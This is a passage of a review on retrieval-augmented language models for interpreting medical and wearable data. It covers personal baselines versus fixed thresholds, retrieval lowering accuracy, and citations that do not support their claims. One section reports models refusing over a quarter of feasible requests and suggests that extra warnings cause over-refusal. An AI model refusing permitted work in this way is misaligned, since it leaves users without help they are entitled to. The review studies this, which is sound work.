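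Lu and colleagues tested the system on 10,341 questions built from the data of 40 people. A language model ranked the system's answers first about 70% of the time, against about 24% for ordinary retrieval and 6% for no retrieval. Three students with medical backgrounds ranked the three methods in the same order on a sample of 100 questions, though they often disagreed with each other. No one checked whether the answers were correct.

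The tests of separate parts are more informative about personal baselines. Answers ranked worst of four versions when the long-term weights came only from the user's own data, with an average rank of 2.47, where 2.5 would mean no preference. Combining the user's data with general knowledge and population patterns gave 2.16. One person's record is probably too short to show reliably which measures move together. Adding the short-term weight, which responds to personal change, improved the average rank among three versions only slightly, from 1.98 to 1.88 when the language model ranked the answers and from 1.95 to 1.92 when the students did.

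Wearable As Graph retrieves linked measures and background facts about them, not studies. Its method could be used to search the literature, where a large ζ for RMSSD would add "reduced heart rate variability" to a query about heart rate. Lu and colleagues did not test this.

### Limiting what the model may claim

A language model can still misinterpret a patient's result when the right comparison has been retrieved. The seven-electrode system of Xu and colleagues addresses this by giving the model information about what the measurements cannot show. Ordinary code analyzes the recording, and the model receives a short summary along with documents on the hardware, the software and these limits.

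One of the summaries concerns "visual cognitive load", roughly how hard a person's visual system is working. The software scores overlapping four-second stretches mainly by how far a brain rhythm called alpha falls below its usual strength in the same recording. It then labels the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the scores low, medium and high, so about a third of any recording will be "high", even if the person dozed throughout. The documents therefore include a warning for the model that the labels are relative to one recording, are not a diagnosis, and cannot be used to compare people. The same warning would suit any finding based on a personal baseline.

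Xu and colleagues wrote 36 questions that the system should accept, accept with conditions, refuse, or describe as not yet possible. Two language models answered each question with four different amounts of background.

| Background given to the model | Correct decision | Feasible requests refused | Strictly safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction only | 58.3% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| Hardware | 70.8% | 16.7% | 45.8% |
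| Hardware and software | 76.4% | 11.1% | 68.1% |
| Everything, including scientific limits | 79.2% | 8.3% | 66.7% |

An answer counted as strictly safe if it made the right decision, included most of the required facts and contained no listed false claim. The generic model never accepted an unsupported request, but it refused more than a quarter of the reasonable ones. Precise limits made the models more useful as well as more accurate. The last step did not increase the number of strictly safe answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that extra warnings may make a model refuse too often, though a difference of one answer in 72 could easily be chance. Because they wrote both the questions and the documents, the gains may be smaller on questions written by outsiders.

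The model still made 15 wrong decisions with full background. In 13 of them, it should have accepted the request with conditions, and in seven of those it accepted without any. These mistakes matter for cut-offs because most statements about a published cut-off hold only for a certain device, age group or prevalence.

Another approach is to check the text after the model has written it. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analyzing brain scans, includes a table that pairs tempting overstatements with allowed wording. For example, a model that predicts behavior in the researchers' own data must be called an internally validated predictive association, not a "clinical biomarker". A reviewer step can then accept a result, accept it with qualifications, send it back, block it or refer it to a human. A similar table for wearables could replace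 "your RMSSD is abnormal" with "your RMSSD is well below your usual value".

### Penalising reliance on thresholds

To discourage weak cut-offs, a system could rank studies lower when their main result rests on one unvalidated cut-off. The prompt could require the model to compare the patient with their own baseline first, and to name the device and population behind any cut-off. A program could check every numerical limit in the finished text against the cited passage. This check would flag the gait system's 10% target for the difference between legs and, if it also covered the signal finding, its 0.5 relevance cut-off. The search could also look for studies of change within individuals.

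As of early December 2026, no published system seems to state a formula for a threshold penalty, so there is no measured effect to report. Brain AI Scientist comes close by instructing the model not to invent thresholds. When the evidence gives no exact number, its report must say so and ask for a clinician to define what change matters.

Zhao and colleagues' scoring discourages the caution that the instructions require. Their keyword version deducts 3 points when a report contains ten or more cautious phrases such as "not specified" or "requires clinician review", 6 points for 20 and 8 for 30. The standard sentence that the instructions prescribe for missing information contains several of these phrases, so a report that uses it often enough loses points. The scoring also deducts 10 points for confident claims in a report with no sourcing language, but only 1 point for wording such as "will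 improve" without a suitable caveat. A team that tuned its system to this score would probably get fewer statements that no valid cut-off exists.

The following penalty is an illustration and does not come from any published system:

new score = old score × (1 − λ*u*)

Here *u* is 1 if a study's main result depends on a single cut-off that nobody has tested on new people, and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier ranking example, the cohort of office workers scored 15.0, the review of young athletes 10.8 and the small wristband study 8.1. Suppose the cohort study's result depends on such a cut-off.

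| λ | Cohort study's new score | Its place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.0 | First |
| 0.3 | 10.5 | Second |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | Last |

A penalty of 0.3 already ranks a study of young athletes above a study of people much like the patient, so fixing one applicability problem has created another. The cohort study may also contain useful results that don't depend on the cut-off, such as how much people's RMSSD varied from night to night. A small λ, together with a label such as "cut-off chosen from this study's own data", would keep the study available to the language model and still warn it about the cut-off.

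### When a fixed limit is the right one

Such penalties are dangerous where a fixed limit protects the patient. Doctors generally treat a blood potassium of 6.5 mmol/L or more as an emergency, because it can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. Suppose a man with kidney disease has had an average potassium of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and his latest result is 6.6. His coefficient of variation is 5%, which gives a reference change value of 13.9%, and his potassium has risen by less than that, 10%. A system that looked only at personal change would report ordinary variation. If it had also ranked threshold-based guidelines lower, the prompt might contain nothing to correct the error.

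The potassium limit generally applies across settings and patients because laboratories measure potassium in the same units with well-controlled methods, and abnormal potassium is dangerous in much the same way in most people. Neither is true of the invented RMSSD limit of 20 ms.

Fixed limits also make sense when trials used them to decide whom to treat. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology* tested a language model's estimates of the ratio of blood pressure beyond a narrowing in a heart artery to the pressure before it. A ratio of 0.89 or less indicates that the narrowing restricts blood flow. Across 32 arteries, retrieved literature reduced the model's average error from 0.064 to 0.029, and the model relied on the published threshold earlier in its reasoning. This greater attention to the threshold was probably an improvement, but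 the study is small. The model correctly cleared all seven arteries without restricted flow, a result compatible with a true rate as low as 59%.

A personal baseline can be unhealthy. The man with a steady RMSSD of 18 ms might have had diabetes for years, which can damage the nerves that control the heart. Comparing him with his own past would not reveal any such damage, but the crude fixed rule would at least prompt a question.

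A baseline drawn from recent readings can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a man's RMSSD falls by 0.2 ms a day, from 41 to 24 ms over 85 days. The median of his previous 28 days would be only about 3 ms above the current value. If the lower edge of his usual range is about 4 ms below that median, a typical reading would count as "within usual" throughout the decline. A system can catch this by also comparing his readings with older ones, such as those from the same month of the previous year, if he still wears the same device.

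These cases are a reason to keep urgent limits out of the ranking. Ordinary code can check them before the search starts and put any breach at the top of the report. *VitalAgent* (2026), an agent that monitors heart recordings, similarly keeps its criteria for detecting atrial fibrillation fixed, though it can change how urgently it delivers an alert.

### Choosing the comparison

The right comparison depends on the question.

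| Question | Comparison | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient in immediate danger? | Absolute threshold | A limit that doctors already act on, checked before any search |
| Should he have a treatment that trials tested? | The threshold from those trials | The same measurement method as in the trials |
| Is a first reading unusual? | Reference range | Healthy people of similar age who used a similar device |
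| Has something changed? | Personal baseline | Enough earlier readings from the same device |
| Is his usual value itself a bad sign? | Reference range and studies of long-term outcomes | Studies that compare people with different usual values |
| What does the change mean? | Studies that followed change within people | Prevalence among people like him, for any positive result |

For the invented patient, the first check finds no emergency, since neither 74 beats per minute nor an RMSSD of 24 ms is dangerous in itself. Both values are unremarkable against the reference range for his age, but both have changed clearly from his baseline. The interpretation should report all three results, because a reader who saw only the change from baseline might call an ambulance, and one who saw only the comparison with the reference range would do nothing. It can then explain what the retrieved studies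 support about the cause and ask him about anything the wristband can't detect, such as a change of medicine.

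## Why retrieval can make medical answers worse

Searching the literature can make a language model's interpretation worse than what it would have written alone, even when the system ranks studies sensibly and chooses the right comparison. In several recent tests, models answered medical questions less accurately with retrieved passages in the prompt than without them. The effect depends on the model, the corpus and the kind of question.

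### Where the errors arise

Sometimes the search misses the evidence the answer needs. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a sick child whose illness a model first took for parvovirus B19, a common childhood infection. The system searched using that guess and never found evidence on the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks.

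In other cases the evidence reaches the prompt but the model ignores or misreads it. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) tested models on written exposure therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients write about their trauma. Many models answered that the therapist may give feedback on the writing in the first session, which therapists typically don't do. Two clinical reviewers considered this a grey area, because a therapist can still comment on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting is legible.

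A passage can also displace something the model would have got right without it. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, asked which cells HIV mainly infects and supplied excerpts from treatment guidelines. The excerpts didn't cover this basic fact, and a model replied only that the information was missing. In Kim and colleagues' work, a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer. GPT-4o, a larger model, called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited examined how the body processes a 400 mg dose, not whether that dose is safe.

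For the invented patient, the search might miss studies on stopping beta-blockers, or the model might overlook such a study among its ten passages. A passage on atrial fibrillation might also lead the model to leave out alcohol and poor sleep, which it would have mentioned without any search.

### Tracing errors through 200 questions

Kim and colleagues measured how often each kind of error occurs. They used 100 questions that patients asked on an online consultation platform and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question they had a list of facts that an adequate answer must contain, 1,924 in total. The embedding model MedCPT picked 16 passages per question from a corpus of PubMed articles, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without the passages, for a total of 800 answers.

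Eighteen medical students, residents and clinical fellows made 80,482 judgments about the passages, citations and answers, mostly by comparing every passage with every essential fact for its question. The number of questions, 200, is a better guide to how much evidence the study provides. The residents and fellows who judged the answers did not know which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

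Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages supported at least one essential fact. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages retrieved did. The passages covered 53.6% of the essential facts for patients' questions and 27.8% for exam cases, which often require a diagnosis before it is clear what to look up.

The models then used the relevant passages poorly.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
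| Cited passages that were relevant (precision) | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant retrieved passages that the answer cited (recall) | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Answers with no factual error, without and with retrieval | 68.0% → 62.0% | 39.5% → 38.5% |
| Change in share of statements that were factual (points) | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Change in share of answers with every essential fact (points) | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Change in share of essential facts covered (points) | −0.3 | −5.3 |

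The abstract reports the largest falls in the table, 6.0 points in factuality and 5.3 in completeness, which come from different models and different ways of counting. The 6-point fall means GPT-4o wrote 12 fewer error-free answers out of 200. Raters agreed only moderately on factuality (0.51, where 1 is perfect), so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but all eight changes were falls.

Kim and colleagues also followed each essential fact from the search to the answer.

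| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o's coverage, without and with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B's coverage, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The contrast between cited and uncited evidence comes partly from how the groups are defined. An answer that omits a fact is unlikely to cite the passage supporting it, so omitted facts tend to end up in the "not cited" group. The "not retrieved" group doesn't have this problem because the search happens before the model writes. Llama-3.1-8B covered 46.7% of the facts in that group from memory, but only 39.4% when its prompt contained 16 passages that lacked them. The model probably used the passages as a guide to what the answer should contain.

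### What better queries and filtering recovered

Kim and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first, a rationale-guided query, used the model's unaided answer as the search text. The second used a small language model, trained on the experts' judgments, to discard any of the top 256 passages that lacked useful evidence. If it discarded all of them, the main model answered without retrieved text.

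They tested both remedies on 2,374 new questions from five exam-style question sets. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on two of the sets and its average over all five.

| Version | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 52.8% | 13.6% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 62.0% | 16.2% | 56.0% |
| With filter | 63.4% | 19.2% | 57.8% |
| With rationale-guided query | 63.0% | 18.6% | 58.7% |
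| With both | 64.8% | 20.6% | 60.5% |

Retrieval with both remedies beat no retrieval by 12.0 points on MedMCQA and 7.0 points on MedXpertQA, but ordinary retrieval alone accounted for 9.2 of the 12.0 points on MedMCQA. Averaged over the five question sets, the remedies added 4.5 points to ordinary retrieval. They most clearly reversed a loss on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 63.6% and the two remedies raised it to 74.0%.

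The gains carried over to notes from real patients. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the notes from 2,019 hospital dermatology consultations and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. Its first suggestion matched a documented diagnosis in 44.2% of cases without retrieval, 52.4% with ordinary retrieval and 54.7% with both remedies. Clinicians also checked 40 cases without knowing which version had produced the lists. Each version missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40, so retrieval did not reduce these errors in this small sample.

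Both remedies remain unreliable. In a check of 27 published clinical cases, 36.3% of the passages the improved system cited were still irrelevant. The number of cases with no relevant passage among the top eight rose from five to six, which could easily be due to chance. The ehrlichiosis error also came from a rationale-guided query.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues tested six language models on several sets of medical questions in their MedRAG benchmark. *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that retrieval raised accuracy by 18% in the best case, compared with step-by-step prompting alone. Kim and colleagues built their system with the MedRAG software, so the software alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

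He et al. got the opposite result with DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from early 2025. They gave it 1,000 MedQA questions and a corpus of 18 medical textbooks, and accuracy fell from 89.5% without retrieval to 85.6% with it. This is a drop of 3.9 percentage points, which they report as a relative fall of 4.36%. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 78.2% to 76.5%, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 55.0% to 56.8%, but both changes could be due to chance.

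Poor search does not seem to explain DeepSeek-R1's fall. In a check on 50 questions, 82% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and the search found 88% of the relevant ones. The textbooks probably contained little that the model had not learned in training. Its median response time also dropped from 26.5 to 12.5 seconds when it had the passages. It may have reasoned for less time when it had text to rely on, although the version with textbooks also ran through different software.

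The HIV benchmark by Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues shows how much the choice of questions matters. GPT-4o scored answers to its 63 open questions from 0 to 5. When the researchers added guideline excerpts for Llama-3.1-8B and for MedGemma-27B, a model adapted to medicine, both models' scores for understanding, reasoning and knowledge fell slightly. The researchers then removed the questions for which a model had stated that the guidelines lacked the information.

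| Questions left after the removal | Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval | MedGemma-27B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about HIV | Worse | Worse |
| Standard patient questions | Better | Better |
| Complex cases | Better | Worse |

The second analysis is a fairer test of what relevant evidence can do, but the first is closer to what a clinic would experience, because a clinic cannot remove the questions its corpus doesn't cover. MedGemma's only gain is weak evidence, since the benchmark started with just ten standard patient questions.

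In *Noise, Distraction, and Mitigation*, Rahat, Safowan and colleagues tested a small medical model, MMed-Llama-3-8B, on 500 questions from PubMedQA, whose answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe". Accuracy was 27.0% without evidence, 68.8% with the ideal passage for each question, and 42.6% with the top abstract from a search of 61,249 abstracts. For 165 questions, the model was right with the ideal passage but wrong with the retrieved abstract.

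| Fault in the retrieved abstract | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On topic but without the answer | 69 | 41.8% |
| Contradicted the correct answer | 62 | 37.6% |
| Irrelevant | 23 | 13.9% |
| Led to an answer that the software could not read | 11 | 6.7% |

Rahat and colleagues describe these cases as failures that retrieval caused. That is true only in comparison with perfect retrieval, because retrieving one abstract still gave much better results than retrieving none. Some abstracts in the "contradicted" group may also come from sound studies that reached a different result. Each PubMedQA answer comes from the conclusion of one paper, and that paper was probably not in the corpus, because the researchers drew the questions and the corpus from separate parts of the dataset.

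With eight abstracts, accuracy fell to 17.6%, below the score with no evidence. Most of the drop was a formatting problem, as the software could not read 59.6% of the answers, compared with 26.2% without evidence. Among the answers it could read, about 44% were right with eight abstracts and about 37% with none.

### Model strength, corpus and question type

Kim and colleagues ran the five exam-style question sets on nine models, and the gains shrank as the models got stronger.

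| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
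| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, scored 2.6 points lower with ordinary retrieval. On 1,278 published clinical cases, its score fell 5.0 points, from 85.4% to 80.4%. The two remedies recovered most of both losses but never raised its score above what it achieved without retrieval. Newer models now outperform GPT-5.4 and probably have even less to gain from retrieval on questions like these. But Kim and colleagues tested only systems that search once for every question. A model that decides when to search, and searches again if the results are poor, could do better.

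Some of this pattern is simple arithmetic. Retrieval corrects some answers that the model would have got wrong and spoils some that it would have got right. If a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly on its own, and retrieval corrects a share *g* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = *g*(1 − *p*) − *hp*

Suppose retrieval corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers (*g*) and spoils 5% of its right ones (*h*). A model that scores 54% without retrieval gains 6.5 percentage points, one that scores 80% gains nothing, and one that scores 90% loses 2.5 points. The rates are the same in all three cases, but a stronger model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil.

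*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (Gupta, Surolia and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed to calculate both shares. The researchers work for Wysa, which makes a mental-health chatbot. Six models sorted 1,680 messages into categories such as "panic attack" or "no risk", with and without being shown similar messages that Wysa's therapists had already labelled. Four of the models show the range of results.

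| Model | Correct alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.3% | 62% | 15% | +24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 46% | 6% | +6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 46% | 14% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.5% | 31% | 7% | +1.6 |

The weakest model again gained most from retrieval. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally good alone, and retrieval corrected the same share of their errors. But it made more than twice as many of Gemini's right answers wrong as Claude's, often by leading Gemini to flag harmless messages. A model's strength alone therefore doesn't show whether retrieval will help, and a team has to test its own model with and without it. This task also favors retrieval more than exam questions do, because a model cannot learn from training how one company's therapists apply their labels.

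The corpus matters for similar reasons. When Kim and colleagues searched Wikipedia alone, or only textbooks and guidelines, accuracy on the published cases fell. Only the full mixture of sources helped both Llama models on every type of question. The HIV team used only guidelines, and He and colleagues used only textbooks, so both corpora were narrow and contained largely settled knowledge. Retrieval can add more when the corpus contains information the model lacks.

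Evidence is harder to retrieve for questions about patients than for questions about facts. In the bachelor's thesis *Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare*, Apawti (2026) tested a system that answers from the Dutch guidelines for general practitioners. The search missed needed evidence in 31% of questions that described a patient and 10% of questions that asked for a fact. In one example, the doctor needed the warning signs a patient should watch for, and the search returned a general description of influenza. Apawti suggests this happens because patients' stories consist of symptoms and risk factors, whereas guidelines are organized by diagnosis and treatment. A language model assigned the error labels with little human checking, so the percentages are approximate.

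Searching for literature on a signal finding has the same difficulty, because the query describes a measurement and most papers are organized around a disease. Interpreting the finding may also require facts that a model hasn't reliably learned, such as the normal night-to-night variation on a particular wristband. Retrieval could therefore help more here than on exam questions, but it could also be harder to do well. None of the tests in this section used a patient's own measurements.

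### Following bad evidence

The most direct way to find out whether models follow bad evidence is to supply it on purpose. Potluri and colleagues designed such a test for written exposure therapy. They wrote 33 questions with clinicians and paired each with three sets of passages:

- correct passages from the treatment guidelines
- the same passages mixed with misleading ones that looked similar
- only plausible passages that did not contain the answer

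The design is good, but the published results don't show how much the misleading passages hurt accuracy. The results table gives each model one score per type of question, without separating the three conditions. It also lists 18 models, although the text refers to 20. Thirteen of the 18 answered every multiple-choice question correctly. The scores may leave out the misleading passages, in which case they don't measure the effect of bad evidence. If they include them, the passages never led these 13 models to a wrong multiple-choice answer, perhaps because the questions were too easy.

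The paper's measure of reasoning is also hard to interpret. Another language model judged how well each answer's reasoning followed from the supplied passages. A high score is good when the passages are correct, but when they are wrong it means the model was misled. Potluri and colleagues praise three models for scoring high even with misleading passages, but one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranks 13th of 18 on this measure in their table.

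The HIV benchmark provides clearer evidence, although the models it tested did not use retrieval. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues added a misleading remark to each of 21 complex cases. One remark was that the model had recently prescribed a treatment that caused pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The medical model Meditron 3 then wrongly named pancreatitis as the main side effect in the new case. Among the models that did worse with such remarks, the average score fell by 0.04 to 0.32 on the five-point scale. These drops are small, but a retrieved passage is also text in the prompt and could mislead a model in the same way.

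In the study by Kim and colleagues, citing irrelevant passages went with a larger drop in factuality for the weaker model. Llama-3.1-8B's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. The models may also have cited irrelevant passages more often on hard questions, which could explain part of the gap.

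Better instructions can help. Rahat and colleagues wrote a prompt with worked examples of recognizing useful evidence, rejecting contradictory evidence and answering in the required format, and accuracy with five abstracts rose from 20.8% to 59.6%. Part of the gain probably came from the formatting examples, since unreadable answers had been a large part of the problem. Teaching a model to reject contradictory evidence carries the same risk as META-RAG's disagreement filter, because the contradicting study may be the correct one.

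### Whether search or hallucination is the tighter limit

Roberts and colleagues expect missed evidence to limit clinical AI more than invented facts, because it is harder to notice and because search improves more slowly than language models. The core of search has improved slowly, and most recent gains have come from steps added around it, such as re-ranking. Standard evaluations also don't show how much a search misses. Experts can't read the whole of a large collection, so evaluators usually pool the top results of several search systems and label only those, and a document that every system missed is not counted.

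Their argument concerns patients' records, but the figures from Kim and colleagues show that the problem can also be serious in a literature search. If none of the 16 passages is relevant for 31% of questions, even the best language model cannot ground its answers to those questions in them.

The main objection is that models also make mistakes when they have the right evidence. Rahat and colleagues' small model answered 31% of questions wrong even with the ideal passage, though stronger models would do better. Many medical errors also have little to do with finding information. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked models to order events, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses from published case reports, and had physicians mark the errors. One model reported an irregular pulse that did not match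 the patient's findings in the emergency department. Web search and step-by-step reasoning each reduced hallucinations in their tests but did not eliminate them.

A literature search can't fix errors of this kind. If the invented patient's record shows when he stopped his beta-blocker and the wristband shows when his heart rate rose, the model has the facts it needs to decide whether stopping the drug could be the cause. But if it reverses the two dates, it will rule out the right explanation.

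Omissions and invented facts may also be linked. In Apawti's test, the system made claims that its passages did not support in 38 of the 61 patient questions where the search had missed evidence (62%), compared with about 15% of the other questions. This suggests that better search would reduce both kinds of error. But the link is partly a result of how Apawti defined fabrication. Apawti counted a claim as fabricated if the retrieved passages did not support it, so a correct statement from the model's memory would also count when the search had missed the relevant page. Checking the claims against the complete guidelines would separate invented facts from remembered ones.

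## Accurate citations that still mislead

A doctor who follows a reference and finds a real paper on heart rate variability will probably trust the sentence it came from. But the doctor needs to know four things, and the paper's existence settles only one of them:

- The cited paper exists.
- It supports the sentence.
- The sentence is true.
- The whole answer gives a fair picture of the evidence and the patient.

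*When fluency outpaces provenance* draws a similar distinction and observes that an ordinary citation often shows only whether the source exists. A paper must exist to support anything, but otherwise each property can hold without the others. The table shows this with four invented reports on the 58-year-old patient.

| Sentence and reference | Paper exists | Supports the sentence | Sentence is true | Whole report is fair |
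|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A low RMSSD is a hallmark of atrial fibrillation", citing a real study that found a high RMSSD | Yes | No | No | No |
| "An RMSSD under 20 ms detects infection with 95% accuracy", citing a study of 30 people that chose the cut-off from its own data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Beta-blockers slow the heart", citing an invented paper, in a report that covers all the likely causes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
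| "Low heart rate variability predicts a higher risk of death", citing a study of heart attack survivors, with no other explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Faithfulness measures only whether the evidence supports an answer. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) reports that models accept altered trial evidence without questioning it, so a perfectly faithful answer can still be false.

### Real papers with the wrong identifier

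Models with web search now rarely invent a paper, but they often point to the wrong one. Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, according to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). The share of faulty references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were entirely invented references. In 77%, the PubMed identifier was real but belonged to a different article, so a reader who checks only that the link opens will miss the error.

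Yesil Science concludes that popular topics are as prone to these errors as obscure ones, because the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.052). This conclusion is too strong, since a p-value so close to the 0.05 threshold leaves a real difference quite possible.

The researchers also tested a remedy, chain-of-verification, in which a language model splits a check into separate questions and answers each before reaching a verdict. On 270 references that experts had already judged, it caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. Ordinary code could probably catch most wrong identifiers by comparing the reference's title with the title PubMed lists for that identifier. A retrieval system can avoid these errors by having software copy the identifier from the corpus instead of having the model write it.

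### How often the source supports the sentence

A correct identifier doesn't ensure that the paper supports the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

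Newer systems still have this problem. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, in September 2026 with 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. A classifier judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. It was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

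These figures can't show whether support has improved since 2025, because the questions, systems and methods differ. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* provides better evidence because it put the same questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and 2026. The share of fully accurate answers rose from 86.9% to 93.4%, and more of the sources were high quality. The share of sources that fully supported the claims rose less, and neither this increase nor the gain in accuracy was statistically significant.

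"Unsupported" can also mean that a source supports only part of a sentence. For *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, researchers checked 4,649 of three models' citations to real papers. The papers fully supported 37.4% of the claims, partly supported 46.7% and did not support 15.9%. With a second judging model, the last figure was 10.6%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, examined partial support more closely. They asked 14 models to answer 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. Software then searched the same guideline sections for better quotes wherever the model's own fell short.

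| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims the quote fully supports | After the search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The larger models copied text accurately, and most of the claims their quotes didn't support were supported elsewhere in the section. A low support score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many claims were false. Missing support still matters to a doctor, because a quote may confirm that a drug lowers blood pressure but not the dose the model gives in the same sentence.

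### Support and accuracy can come apart

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the overviews against the physicians' criteria. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of its statements that the sources supported. Overviews without citations scored about as well (40.4%) as those with them (39.2%).

One possible reason is that the model answers mostly from memory and attaches sources afterwards. Work by van Dort and Heuss, summarized in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), fits this explanation. They traced the process inside a retrieval-augmented model and found that whether the model cites a passage is separable from whether the statement came from that passage.

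Another explanation is that 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content, which checking citations can't reveal. Errors by the two automatic graders would also hide a weak relationship, so the result does not prove that good sources are useless. But it means that a high rate of supported statements is poor evidence that a medical answer is good.

### Evidence about the wrong drug

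A sentence can report its source accurately and still mislead if it doesn't say that the source studied something other than what the reader asked about. Suppose a doctor asks about a new drug for a disease, and the search returns a trial of an older drug from the same class. The model writes "In a randomised trial, treatment cut relapses by 40%" and cites the trial. The figure and citation are correct, but the reader will assume the trial tested the new drug.

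*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) named the error in which an answer cites real sources and invents no facts, but its evidence concerns the wrong drug. Such an answer can pass the usual automatic checks. In tests designed to provoke the error, rates across 13 models ranged from 8% to 87%. Medical fine-tuning (extra training on medical text) did not protect the models, and rates among fine-tuned models reached 86.7%.

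Those rates are for the worst conditions. In a deployed system, the researchers found the error in 7.8% of 740 drug–disease pairs. For recently approved drugs, the rate was 13.6%, probably because new drugs have fewer studies of their own, so a search returns more studies of related drugs.

To find the cause, Caruzzo and colleagues removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models stopped attributing results to the wrong drug, but the same questions still led to errors, all of them invented claims. The retrieved text determined which kind of error the models made. Filtering out studies of related drugs could therefore replace a misattributed fact with an invented one, unless the system can also abstain.

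Their remedy is to check whether the evidence applies to the drug in the question. Compared with human judgments, 97.0% of the check's warnings were correct, and it caught 98.7% of the cases where the evidence did not apply. They report that no existing evaluation framework included such a check.

For the invented patient, the equivalent error would be confusing two measures of heart rate variability. Many heart studies report SDNN, the standard deviation of the gaps between heartbeats, which reflects slow changes over the day as well as the rapid ones that RMSSD captures. A model could easily present an SDNN result as evidence about his RMSSD. A check for this error would need to compare the measure, the device and the direction of change. Caruzzo and colleagues tested drugs, so their detection rates may not apply here.

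### Retracted papers and superseded guidelines

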